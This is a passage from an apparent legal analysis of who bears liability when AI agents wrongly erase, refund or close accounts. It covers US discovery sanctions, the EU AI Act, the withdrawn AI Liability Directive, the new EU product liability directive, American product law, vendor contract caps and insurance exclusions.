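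On 26 June 2025 District Judge Sidney Stein left the preservation order in place. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he thought it permissible to infer that some users delete chats because they may be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The parties then agreed to end the general duty from 26 September. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI had to keep the data it already held, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving chats from agreed accounts.

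The agreement avoided a ruling on whether the American order or European privacy law should prevail. In *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, Maatman, Donoho and Ryan nevertheless conclude that courts won't accept a conflict with privacy law alone as an excuse for deleting possible evidence. They advise companies to build controls that can pause deletion by user, region or product. Orders in one case are weak evidence of how courts in general will rule, but the controls are still useful because a company that can pause deletion for one customer is less likely to face an order covering all of them.

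### When the evidence is gone

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers lost electronic evidence in US federal courts. It applies if a party should have kept the information for litigation, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and can't restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side's case, the court can order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss.

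The court can go further only if the party "acted with the intent to deprive" its opponent of the evidence. It may then tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavourable, or decide the case against that party. The federal appeals court in New York confirmed in *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025) that carelessness isn't enough for these sanctions.

Software has no intent to deprive another party of evidence, so if an AI agent erased a record under a litigation hold, the court would have to look for that intent in the people who ran the agent. It could find it in a manager who knew about the hold and left the agent running so that it would delete damaging messages. If the manager merely forgot to tell the agent about the hold, the company would risk only the milder measures. Disobeying a court order is riskier, because Rule 37(b) allows severe sanctions without proof of intent to deprive.

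The publishers invoked both rules when they asked the court to sanction OpenAI in July 2026. The News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order. They say this is partly why it had to replace more than a million of the 20 million chats sampled for the case. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury that it deleted billions of logs. *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (MLex, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history". The court had apparently not ruled on the request by mid-November, when *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that Stein would soon consider whether training on copyrighted works is fair use.

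The same filing describes an AI tool that redacted too much. OpenAI used the tool to remove personal details from the sample it handed over in December 2025. The tool made more than 19 billion redactions, and Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI still had the underlying chats, so it could produce a less redacted version about five weeks later. If the tool had altered the only copy, the evidence would have been lost.

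### Who bears the risk of a wrong rule

Before an agent can apply these laws, someone usually has to turn them into instructions, such as "keep refund records for six years" or "erase nothing that is under a litigation hold". If an instruction is wrong, the agent does something the law did not require, and the company can't rely on the excuse that the law required it. The affected person can still claim against the company that owed her the duty, even if someone else wrote the instruction.

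Between the businesses, the loss naturally falls on the one that wrote the instruction. A retailer that sets the tax period to five years is responsible for that error. If the vendor sold the agent with that period built in, the retailer has good grounds to recover the loss from the vendor, subject to their contract. Product liability law excuses some defects that result from complying with legal requirements, but that excuse would not cover the vendor's error because no law required the wrong period.

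Responsibility is harder to trace if nobody writes a rule and the model interprets the legislation afresh for each request. The retailer, rather than its customers, bears the risk of a misreading here too, because it chose to rely on the model. It also loses useful evidence, because a defence such as section 44 requires that someone at the company held a belief and had reasons for it. A rule that a lawyer has checked and approved helps to prove this, whereas a model's explanation of its own reading doesn't prove that anyone at the company held such a belief.

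## What the EU AI Act requires and what it leaves to other law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI specifically, whereas the laws discussed so far also apply to a clerk or an old billing program. The Act imposes duties on developers and deployers and lets regulators enforce them through orders and fines, but it gives injured people no general right to compensation. A customer whose data an agent wrongly erased can complain to a regulator under Article 85. To recover her loss, she has to rely on her existing rights under the GDPR, her contract or national tort law, which the Act does not change.

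The Act doesn't apply to the retailer in the Anna Clarke case because the retailer and both customers are in England. It would apply if the retailer were in Ireland, or if the retailer were outside the EU but people in the EU received its agent's output.

### Which agents are high-risk

Most of the Act's duties concern AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 6, some systems are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a lift, that needs an outside safety check. An agent that moves money or deletes records is high-risk only if its use appears in Annex III, a closed list covering eight areas such as employment, law enforcement and essential services. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets the list. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports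 that the Commission promised a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026.

The classification depends on the purpose for which the developer intends the system, not on how much damage a mistake would do.

| Agent's task | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund a shop's customer, erase her data or close her account | No | Annex III lists no such use |
| Stop or reclaim a housing benefit | Yes | The list covers systems that "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" essential public benefits |
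| Cancel a tax debt | No | The Commission doesn't count tax relief as a benefit |
| Withdraw an overdraft after reassessing the customer's finances | Probably | The list covers evaluating a person's creditworthiness |
| Close a bank account after a money-laundering check | Usually not | It becomes high-risk if the system also assesses creditworthiness |
| Refuse a claim on a health insurance policy | No | The list covers assessing risks and setting prices, not handling claims |
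| Close a courier's account on a delivery platform | Probably | The list covers ending work-related contracts |

The retailer's agent is therefore not high-risk, even if it erases data with no human review. A benefits agent remains high-risk when an employee approves every action, because the Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, not as a way to avoid the classification.

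Oddly, the list classes an agent that cuts a housing benefit by €20 a month as high-risk, but not one that refuses a €20,000 health insurance claim. The lamp seller's account is probably not covered, though it is a borderline case. She earns money through it, as a courier does, and the Act's recitals extend "work-related" contracts to people who provide services through platforms, but she sells goods.

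Whether people can undo a system's results matters only when the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III. Article 7 lists reversibility among the factors the Commission must weigh. The Commission can add uses only within the eight existing areas, so covering ordinary shop refunds would probably take new legislation.

A system with a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk classification if it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has finished, checks past decisions for inconsistencies, or prepares for a later assessment. A system that profiles people, for example by using their data to predict how reliable they are, is never exempt. According to the Commission, a chatbot that tells a caseworker a claimant's age can be exempt, but one that answers legal questions about the claimant's case can't, because its answers influence the decision. Developers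 decide for themselves whether a system is exempt, but they must document their reasons and register the system. A regulator can overrule them, and can fine a developer that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk duties.

An agent that itself stops a payment could hardly qualify. If one agent reads the tenancy records, another calculates what the tenant is owed and a third stops the payment, the Commission would assess them together, so dividing the work wouldn't help. The Commission specifically mentions agentic systems. Under its general principles, a vendor also can't rely on a term excluding high-risk uses if the vendor's advertising promotes them.

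### The duties for a benefits agent

Suppose a housing office in Dublin uses an AI agent to end payments to tenants who have moved out. A tenant named Anna Clarke moves out, and the agent stops payments to a different tenant with the same name. The housing office is the deployer, and its vendor is the developer.

Article 9 requires the developer to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them through the system's design as far as technically feasible, and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Confusing tenants who share a name is foreseeable, so the vendor would have to test for it before selling the agent. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the developer must state in the instructions, but the Act doesn't specify a number. A single accuracy figure, such as a τ-bench score, also wouldn't distinguish payments wrongly stopped from payments wrongly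 continued.

Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically. Article 14 requires the developer to design it so that people can oversee it. They must be able to remain aware of automation bias, "disregard, override or reverse" the system's output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

The Act contains no specific rule on irreversible acts. A stop button is useful if the agent is working through 4,000 tenancies and the first complaint arrives after 50, but not against a single deletion that takes nine seconds, like the one at PocketOS. The power to reverse an output doesn't help either once the agent has permanently erased a file. Article 14 therefore arguably requires the developer to let a person override an erasure before it happens. But the article requires only oversight proportionate to the risk and the context, so a developer could argue that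 logging and spot checks are enough.

Article 26 requires the housing office to use the agent according to its instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the office has reason to think the agent presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use of the agent and tell the vendor and the regulator. It must also tell tenants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. As a public body, the office must assess the agent's effects on fundamental rights before it starts using the agent.

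Companies and public bodies must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A wrongful erasure can go unnoticed for much longer. Keivan Navaie, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests keeping one record of an agent's plans and tool calls that serves both the AI Act and the GDPR. For that record to be of much use in a lawsuit, the deployer would have to keep it longer than the AI Act's minimum and justify the longer period under data protection law.

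### When a deployer takes on the developer's duties

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider, with the developer's duties, if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies such a system, and it remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these is the easiest to do by accident with an AI agent, because a deployer can change what the agent does by rewriting its instructions. If the housing office bought a shop's refund agent and told it to reclaim overpaid benefits, the office would become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to do the risk management, testing and documentation itself, although it did not design the agent and may not know how it searches for people.

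In July 2026, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union clarified how the original vendor must help when someone else turns its system into a high-risk one. Under their amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the vendor is no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. These duties don't apply if the vendor clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A housing office that ignored this restriction would have all of the developer's duties but no right to the documents it needed to fulfil them.

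Under the Omnibus, when a high-risk agent runs on another company's model, the agent's provider and the model developer must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider will receive. Regulators will be able to fine companies that fail to cooperate.

### What applies now

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the Omnibus took effect on 27 July.

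| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First prohibited uses, and the duty to promote AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Duty to mark AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
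| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

Even after December 2027, the duties won't cover a high-risk system that was already on the market unless its design changes significantly. The exemption extends to later copies of the same type and model, so a vendor could keep selling an unchanged agent to new customers. But vendors update AI agents often, and replacing the underlying language model can change how an agent handles every request. That looks like a significant change, though the Omnibus doesn't specifically address it. Systems intended for public authorities, such as the housing office's, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

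Few of the Act's requirements apply to an ordinary customer-service agent. The vendor must design it so that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and so that software can recognise the text it generates as artificial. The retailer must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with it. The Omnibus weakened this duty. Companies used to have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but they no longer need to guarantee any particular level, so an employee's approval of a wrong erasure doesn't prove a breach. None of these rules requires anyone to check which of the customers named Anna Clarke made the request.

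The Omnibus mentions agentic AI in a list of codes that describe which technologies an outside assessor is qualified to examine. That list does not create a separate category of duties for agents.

The maximum fine for breaching the AI Act's high-risk or transparency duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower, and the Omnibus extended this lower cap to somewhat larger companies. The GDPR's maximum is €20 million or 4%, so even a deployer of a high-risk system faces a larger maximum fine under the GDPR than under the AI Act if its agent erases the wrong person's data.

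National regulators will enforce most of these rules. The Commission's AI Office supervises agents whose developer also made the underlying model, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure and some financial services. The Office can inspect premises, order companies to keep data, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on companies that do not cooperate. National regulators still supervise retailers that buy such agents.

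### Using a breach of the Act in a lawsuit

A breach of the Act can still help a claimant whose right to compensation comes from another law. In a negligence case, a court may treat the Act's duties as evidence of what a careful company would do. If the housing office let untrained staff oversee the agent, the tenant could point to Article 26 to show carelessness. A claimant might even cite the high-risk duties against an ordinary retailer, though the retailer could answer that the legislature chose not to impose them on shops.

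Some countries make a company liable for breaching a law that exists to protect people like the claimant. German law has such a rule, and it can cover purely financial loss, which is otherwise hard to recover there. It is unsettled whether the rule applies to the AI Act. The Act's aim of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights supports the claimant, but the Act leaves enforcement to regulators and barely mentions financial interests.

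The closest precedent favours claimants. In a 2023 case against Mercedes-Benz, the CJEU held that EU rules on approving car models also protect individual buyers, so a buyer whose car had an illegal emissions device must be able to claim compensation from the manufacturer. Regulators enforce those rules, as they do the AI Act, and neither contains a right to damages. But the court relied on the link a manufacturer creates with each buyer by issuing a certificate that the car complies, and a tenant receives no such document about the housing office's agent.

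The breach must also have caused the loss. If a caseworker noticed the mistake but the agent had no override, the developer's breach of Article 14 contributed to the loss. If the office breached the Act by deleting its logs after three months, the deletion did not stop anyone's payments, although a court may be less willing to believe the office's account of what happened.

The Act provides some help with evidence. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system in Annex III can demand an explanation of the system's role. The Omnibus postponed the rules that make a system high-risk but not Article 86 itself, so the right probably has no practical effect before December 2027. Since 27 July 2026, consumer organisations have also been able to bring collective actions over breaches of the Act, though members of the group still need a right to compensation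 under some other law.

The Act affects civil claims most directly through product liability, because breaching a mandatory safety requirement can lead a court to presume that a product was defective.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission had planned a companion law for people harmed by AI. According to its *AI liability directive* page, the European Parliament called in 2020 for strict liability for operators of high-risk systems. The directive the Commission proposed in September 2022 instead kept the requirement of fault. It would have let courts order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, and presume that the company had breached its duty if it refused. If the claimant proved fault, courts could also have presumed that the fault caused what the AI did, unless the defendant disproved it.

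In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. It confirmed the decision that July, Euronews (2025) reported. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* describes a general lack of interest among governments, some of which doubted that the directive was needed once the EU had extended product liability to software. The announcement also came just after Vice President JD Vance had criticised European AI regulation in Paris, and Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) suggests that American pressure may have played a part. But the proposal's prospects had already looked doubtful before then.

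Axel Voss, who led the Parliament's work on the proposal, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" (Kroet, 2025). Wiggin quotes him as saying the Commission had chosen legal uncertainty and a "Wild West approach that only benefits Big Tech". Digital Watch's *EU delays AI liability directive due to stalled negotiations* reports that the Parliament's internal market committee voted to keep working on the proposal, though one member, Andreas Schwab, wanted to see the effects of the AI Act first. ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reports that some in the industry welcomed the withdrawal as a way to tidy up overlapping rules.

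The Commission's Henna Virkkunen later argued that the directive would have produced fragmented rules across the EU, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). Each country does write its own law to implement a directive, but national negligence laws already differ, and without the directive they lack even a common minimum for AI. Virkkunen's argument is a better reason to replace the directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every country, than to drop it without a replacement.

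The directive would have done little for either Anna Clarke. Its disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems, and its presumption of causation applied to other AI only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove. In the Bristol customer's GDPR claim, the retailer already has to prove that it was not responsible. The tenant in Dublin had more to gain, because she could have obtained the housing office's evidence and would not have had to reconstruct how its agent reached its result. But she would still have lost if the office and the vendor had both been careful, since the directive did not cover harm that was nobody's fault.

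## Passing the loss to the developer: product liability, contracts and insurance

Before the EU dropped the AI Liability Directive, it had already extended another liability law to AI developers. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive, makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay for certain kinds of harm even if it was careful. If an AI agent destroys someone's data, that person can claim compensation directly from the agent's developer. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the deployer still bears most of the cost of a wrong refund or account closure unless a contract or an insurance policy shifts it.

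### Who can claim, and against whom

The directive doesn't apply in England. Suppose instead that the retailer and its vendor are German, and that the agent erases the records of the wrong Anna Clarke, who lives in Bremen.

Software counts as a product under the directive however the vendor supplies it, including as an online service. German courts therefore won't face the doubt that exists in Britain about whether the Consumer Protection Act covers software. Information still doesn't count as a product, so a reader can't use the directive to sue over bad advice in an e-book. The legislators describe software as capable of causing damage "through its execution", which fits an agent that deletes a record better than a chatbot that misstates a refund policy.

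Only natural persons can claim for their own losses under the directive, so the retailer can't use it to recover the £80 its agent sent to the wrong card.

| Company | Liable to the Bremen customer? |
|---|---|
| Agent vendor | Yes, as the manufacturer |
| Model developer | Yes, if a defect in its model made the agent defective, unless it proves that the vendor's design or instructions were to blame |
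| Retailer using the vendor's agent | Normally no |
| Retailer that built the agent for its own use | Yes, as the manufacturer |
| Volunteers who released free open-source software that the vendor built in | No, but the vendor is liable for defects in it |
| Importer or authorised representative | Yes, if the manufacturer is outside the EU |

A retailer that buys an agent can also become its manufacturer if it puts its own name on the agent and so presents itself as the maker. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this rule to companies that sell agents under their own brand. It is less clear whether the rule covers a shop that puts its logo on a chat window, since customers may think the logo shows whom they are talking to, not who wrote the software.

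The retailer also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the agent outside the vendor's control and puts it to use. Suppose the vendor sold the agent to answer questions about deliveries, and the retailer connected it to a tool that erases records. That changes the agent's purpose and adds a new hazard, so the retailer would probably be the manufacturer of the modified agent, unless the vendor had foreseen the change in its risk assessment.

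If the vendor and the model developer are both liable, the customer can recover the whole amount from either, and the one that pays can seek recourse from the other under national law. The directive lets a manufacturer waive this recourse by contract against a software component supplier that is a small company. Covington (2025) noted in an August 2026 update that the German and Slovak drafts omitted this rule, and that the German government considered it unnecessary because contract law already allows such waivers.

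### When an AI agent is defective

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the product's ability to keep learning, and the effect of other products connected to it.

Several of the vendor's likely arguments fail under this test. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes, so the vendor can't rely on nobody having predicted the wrong customer number. A warning doesn't make an unsafe product safe, so the vendor can't rely on a line in the manual telling shops to check every action. An employee's approval of the erasure doesn't help the vendor much either, because foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration, and an employee who approves hundreds of similar lines a day will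 have some. The vendor owes the customer the same amount even if the retailer was careless.

It is much less clear how often an agent may fail before it counts as defective. Suppose a vendor's agent erases the wrong record once in 10,000 requests, and human clerks do so twice in 10,000. The vendor would argue that nobody is entitled to expect perfection, and that its agent is safer than the clerks it replaced.

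The Bremen customer could answer by comparing the agent to a bottle of mineral water. If one bottle in a million explodes, courts treat that bottle as defective, even if the rest are fine. But the exploding bottle differs physically from the others, whereas the same software erased her records and handled the other 9,999 requests correctly. A court would have to decide whether an occasional wrong output is like the exploding bottle or like the residual risk of a sound design. She can avoid this problem if she can trace the error to a specific design choice, such as searching by name alone when the database also holds addresses.

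### Evidence and presumptions

The customer has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which is difficult when the vendor has the technical records. Under the directive, once she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the vendor to present the evidence in an understandable form.

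The court presumes the product was defective if the vendor doesn't disclose that evidence, if the product violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. Erasing the records of a woman who had requested nothing looks like an obvious malfunction. The vendor might argue that its agent prepared an action and a human approved it.

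If none of these applies but technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she needs to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of her loss. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works or how that makes her case hard to prove. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules still leave a gap for AI agents, because the retailer may hold the most useful logs. The directive covers disclosure only between the parties to the lawsuit, and national law governs evidence held by others. If the customer sues only the vendor, she may first have to use her GDPR right of access to ask the retailer what happened to her records.

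Countries are also implementing these rules differently. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland and Sweden have proposed a less demanding test than "excessive difficulties", although the directive doesn't expressly allow this. Covington reports that Denmark's draft lets courts order a defendant to compile new documents from existing information, while Finland's limits orders to how existing evidence is presented.

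### Destroyed data as damage

The 1985 directive covered death, personal injury and damage to property. The new one adds the destruction or corruption of data "not used for professional purposes", including the cost of recovering them. If the claimant can recover the data free of charge, for instance from a backup, there may be no loss to compensate.

The exclusion for professional use is stricter for data than for physical property. A laptop used for both work and private life is covered, but a file used for both is not. The Bremen customer can claim for the receipt for her home fridge, but not for her lamp business's stock lists or the receipt for a drill she uses both on lamps and around the house.

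The directive doesn't specify whose use counts, which could matter more for wrongful erasure than anything else in it. The retailer also uses the customer's order history, for accounts and marketing. If that counts as professional use, the directive excludes almost all the data that companies hold about their customers and mainly protects files that people keep for themselves. The legislators' example is files deleted from a hard drive.

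The European Parliament and the Council link the exclusion to the aim of compensating only natural persons, which suggests looking at how the injured person used the data. But they also wanted to avoid excessive litigation, and allowing compensation for data in every company's customer database would permit many lawsuits. The first aim seems the better guide, because the retailer's bookkeeping has no bearing on whether the customer was acting privately. Courts have not yet decided the point.

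A lost receipt may cost her nothing until an appliance breaks. If her fridge fails under warranty and the manufacturer refuses to repair it without a receipt, the repair bill is arguably a material loss resulting from the destroyed data. She has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable, but her right normally expires ten years after the product went on the market. A threshold like the one in the old directive would often have blocked claims this small, but Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the €500 deduction for property damage is ending.

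Compensation for distress depends on national law. According to Covington, Germany's draft applied the country's general civil-law principles. These mostly limit such compensation to injuries to interests like health and liberty. The Bremen customer would therefore do better to claim for distress under the GDPR, which the directive does not affect.

### What the directive leaves out

Purely financial loss doesn't trigger liability under the directive. The customer can't recover her lost lamp sales from the vendor under it, because the closure damaged no property and the shop's data were for business use. The misdirected refund damaged no property either. Of the three operations, only a wrongful erasure can normally lead to a product claim, and only for private data.

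The same gap affects people who use AI agents to manage their own money. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give their login details to an AI agent would bear any resulting losses. Even if the agent was defective, the directive wouldn't let them recover the money from its developer.

A new AI liability law could cover such losses, and some members of the European Parliament want one. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian member Brando Benifei discusses the gaps that the withdrawn directive left and the case for a renewed European approach. But lawmakers are split over bringing such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

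### The vendor's defences

A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from complying with legal requirements, but compliance has to be "precisely the reason" for the defect. The GDPR requires the retailer to erase the data of the person who asked, but no rule requires an agent to search for that data by name alone.

The defence would work if the law itself dictated the faulty step. Suppose a statute required agents to match people in a public register by name and date of birth only, and two people shared both. The vendor could not lawfully have built a more careful search. A deadline is different, because it limits how long a check can take but does not forbid checks.

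Another defence protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge at the time. This defence would fail for the vendor, because confusing people with the same name is a well-known error. A model developer might succeed if its model failed in a way that no researcher had yet described. Most countries that have published laws or drafts keep this defence, according to Covington, but Finland's draft doesn't include it.

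Manufacturers can usually avoid liability for a defect that arose after they sold the product. They can't use this defence for software and updates that remain within their control. If a new model version makes the agent start mixing up customers in March, the vendor is liable even though the version it sold in January worked well.

### Which countries have adopted it

EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, but many were not on course to do so. Reed Smith surveyed all 27 countries around August, and Germany has since moved into the first row of this table.

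| Stage | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

The German parliament passed its law in October, and it applies from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November, but Januschewsky found that the government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. Other countries in the lower rows may also have acted since August.

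A person can't normally enforce a directive against a private company until her country has adopted it. Because Spain is late in adopting this one, a customer in Madrid would have to argue that Spanish courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, or seek compensation from the state for the delay.

Even in Germany, the new rules cover only products that came onto the market after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith reports that a correction moved this date from 9 December. The old directive still applies to an agent first sold in November 2026, so a customer whose data the agent destroys may have no product claim. A substantial modification brings the agent under the new rules, even if the vendor makes the change through an update. It is unclear whether each new subscription to an unchanged online agent counts as placing a product on the market.

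### Product claims in the United States

American product liability law comes mainly from state courts, which disagree about whether software counts as a product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the case law, defines products as tangible goods but extends the term to other things that are distributed and used similarly enough.

The best-known ruling on an AI product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, and his mother sued its developer. In May 2025 a federal trial court let her product claims go forward. Judge Anne Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle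 in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the app was defective.

The distinction between design and ideas would favour a claimant whose data an agent had erased, because deleting a record expresses no idea. The ruling on Google suggests that a claimant might have a claim against the model developer as well as the vendor. Neither point binds other courts, because this was an early ruling by a trial court.

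Courts that accept a product claim will probably ask whether a safer design was feasible, according to Frankfurt Kurnit. That should be easy to show here, because the vendor could have made its agent ask for an order number whenever a search returned two people. A claimant could also argue that the vendor failed to warn deployers of known limitations. This claim is weaker if the vendor told retailers in its documentation that searches by name can return several customers. Florida's attorney general is using product theories against OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT is addictive and unreliable without meaningful safeguards. Frankfurt Kurnit explains that claimants choose such theories partly to avoid section 230.

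A claimant who gets past these obstacles still faces the economic loss rule, which generally bars recovery of purely financial losses in tort. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the Supreme Court held that when a defective product damages only itself, the buyer can't sue the manufacturer in tort and must rely on the contract. That was a maritime case, but most states follow a similar rule.

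A marketplace seller is closer to the claimants in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). Local businesses lost customers after a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes. California's Supreme Court refused to let the businesses recover the lost income because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. The court kept an exception for special relationships, which it had recognised in 1979 for a restaurant whose landlord's contractor finished building work late. An individual seller would struggle to use that exception against a vendor whose agent serves hundreds of marketplaces, since the vendor didn't design the agent with her in mind.

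A claimant whose data were destroyed might argue that she has lost property as well as money. American courts disagree on whether electronic data count as property. Without that argument, an American seller's best claim is usually under her contract with the marketplace.

### What the retailer can recover from its vendor

In most cases, then, the deployer pays first. Under Article 82(5) of the GDPR, the retailer in England can seek to recover compensation it paid because of the erasure, and it may have a claim for contribution under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. The recourse right in the product liability directive wouldn't help an ordinary deployer even in Germany, because it applies only between companies liable for the defective product.

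The contract can limit all of these rights. In 2025 the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic capped each company's total liability at roughly what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months and excluded lost profits and other indirect losses. Both companies promised to defend business customers against claims that their services infringed intellectual property, but neither made a similar general promise about claims from people harmed by an agent's mistake. Both left customers to judge whether the model's output suited their purpose, with human review where appropriate. Salesforce, which sells customer-service agents under the name Agentforce, also used a twelve-month cap in its main services agreement.

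A retailer that accepts standard terms like these has very little protection against repeated mistakes, though developers revise such terms often and large customers negotiate their own. If a retailer pays its vendor £60,000 a year to handle 100,000 requests, each request costs 60 pence. Compensation of £1,750 for one wrong erasure equals the fees for about 2,900 requests, and 35 such claims would exceed the cap.

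Caps can also be lower further along the chain. If the vendor pays £15,000 of its £60,000 to a model developer whose terms cap liability at twelve months' fees, the vendor can recover at most £15,000 from that developer, even if the model caused every mistake.

Frankfurt Kurnit expects many of the first big disputes over AI agents to arise between businesses and their vendors. A business can demand an indemnity for malfunctions or unauthorised autonomous conduct, and a vendor can make human oversight a condition of the contract. In the Anna Clarke case, the retailer had authorised its agent to erase data, so the vendor could argue that a mistaken erasure wasn't "unauthorised". An indemnity for any action on a customer's records that the customer hadn't requested would avoid that argument. The oversight clause would cause the retailer less trouble, because an employee approved the erasure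 on a screen that the vendor had designed. If the retailer had switched approvals off, it would probably have broken the contract and weakened its claim.

The statutory rights don't clearly override these terms. The 1978 Act preserves enforceable contract terms that regulate or exclude contribution. The GDPR doesn't expressly allow a controller and a processor to limit recourse between themselves, but it doesn't forbid it either. Such a cap doesn't reduce what the customer can claim. An English court could refuse to apply an unreasonable cap in a vendor's standard terms under the Unfair Contract Terms Act, but this protection may not be available if the contract specifies American law, as American vendors' contracts often do.

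In an EU country that has adopted the new directive, the retailer might avoid the cap by taking over the customer's claim. The directive lets someone who has acquired an injured person's right sue in their place, and a contract can't limit the manufacturer's liability "in relation to the injured person". The retailer could pay the Bremen customer for her lost receipt, take over her claim and sue the vendor. The vendor would answer that the retailer had agreed to the cap and isn't the injured person. The directive doesn't settle who is right. Even if the retailer won, it could recover only the part of the loss that the directive covers.

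### What insurance covers

Companies have traditionally relied on several kinds of policy for mistakes by their staff and software, and each covers only part of the risk.

| Policy | What it mainly covers | Likely gap when an AI agent errs |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury, property damage, and some claims such as defamation | The standard American form excludes loss of electronic data |
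| Professional liability (errors and omissions) | Customers' financial losses from mistakes in a service | A retailer may not have it, and some insurers now exclude AI |
| Cyber | Data breaches and the cost of restoring systems | Some policies require an attack or a security failure |
| Crime | Theft and fraud | A refund sent by mistake is neither |

A cyber policy could lead to the same dispute as the GDPR's definition of a breach. Because the agent used valid credentials, an insurer may deny that any security failed. The retailer has a better argument under a policy that also covers "system failure" or operational error.

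Insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These change little for erasures, refunds and closures, because a general liability policy would seldom have paid for such losses anyway. A broader exclusion that the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted in 2025 could have more effect, because it applies to professional liability policies and to claims arising from almost any use of AI. A retailer with this clause in its policy would lose the cover most likely to pay for a seller's lost income.

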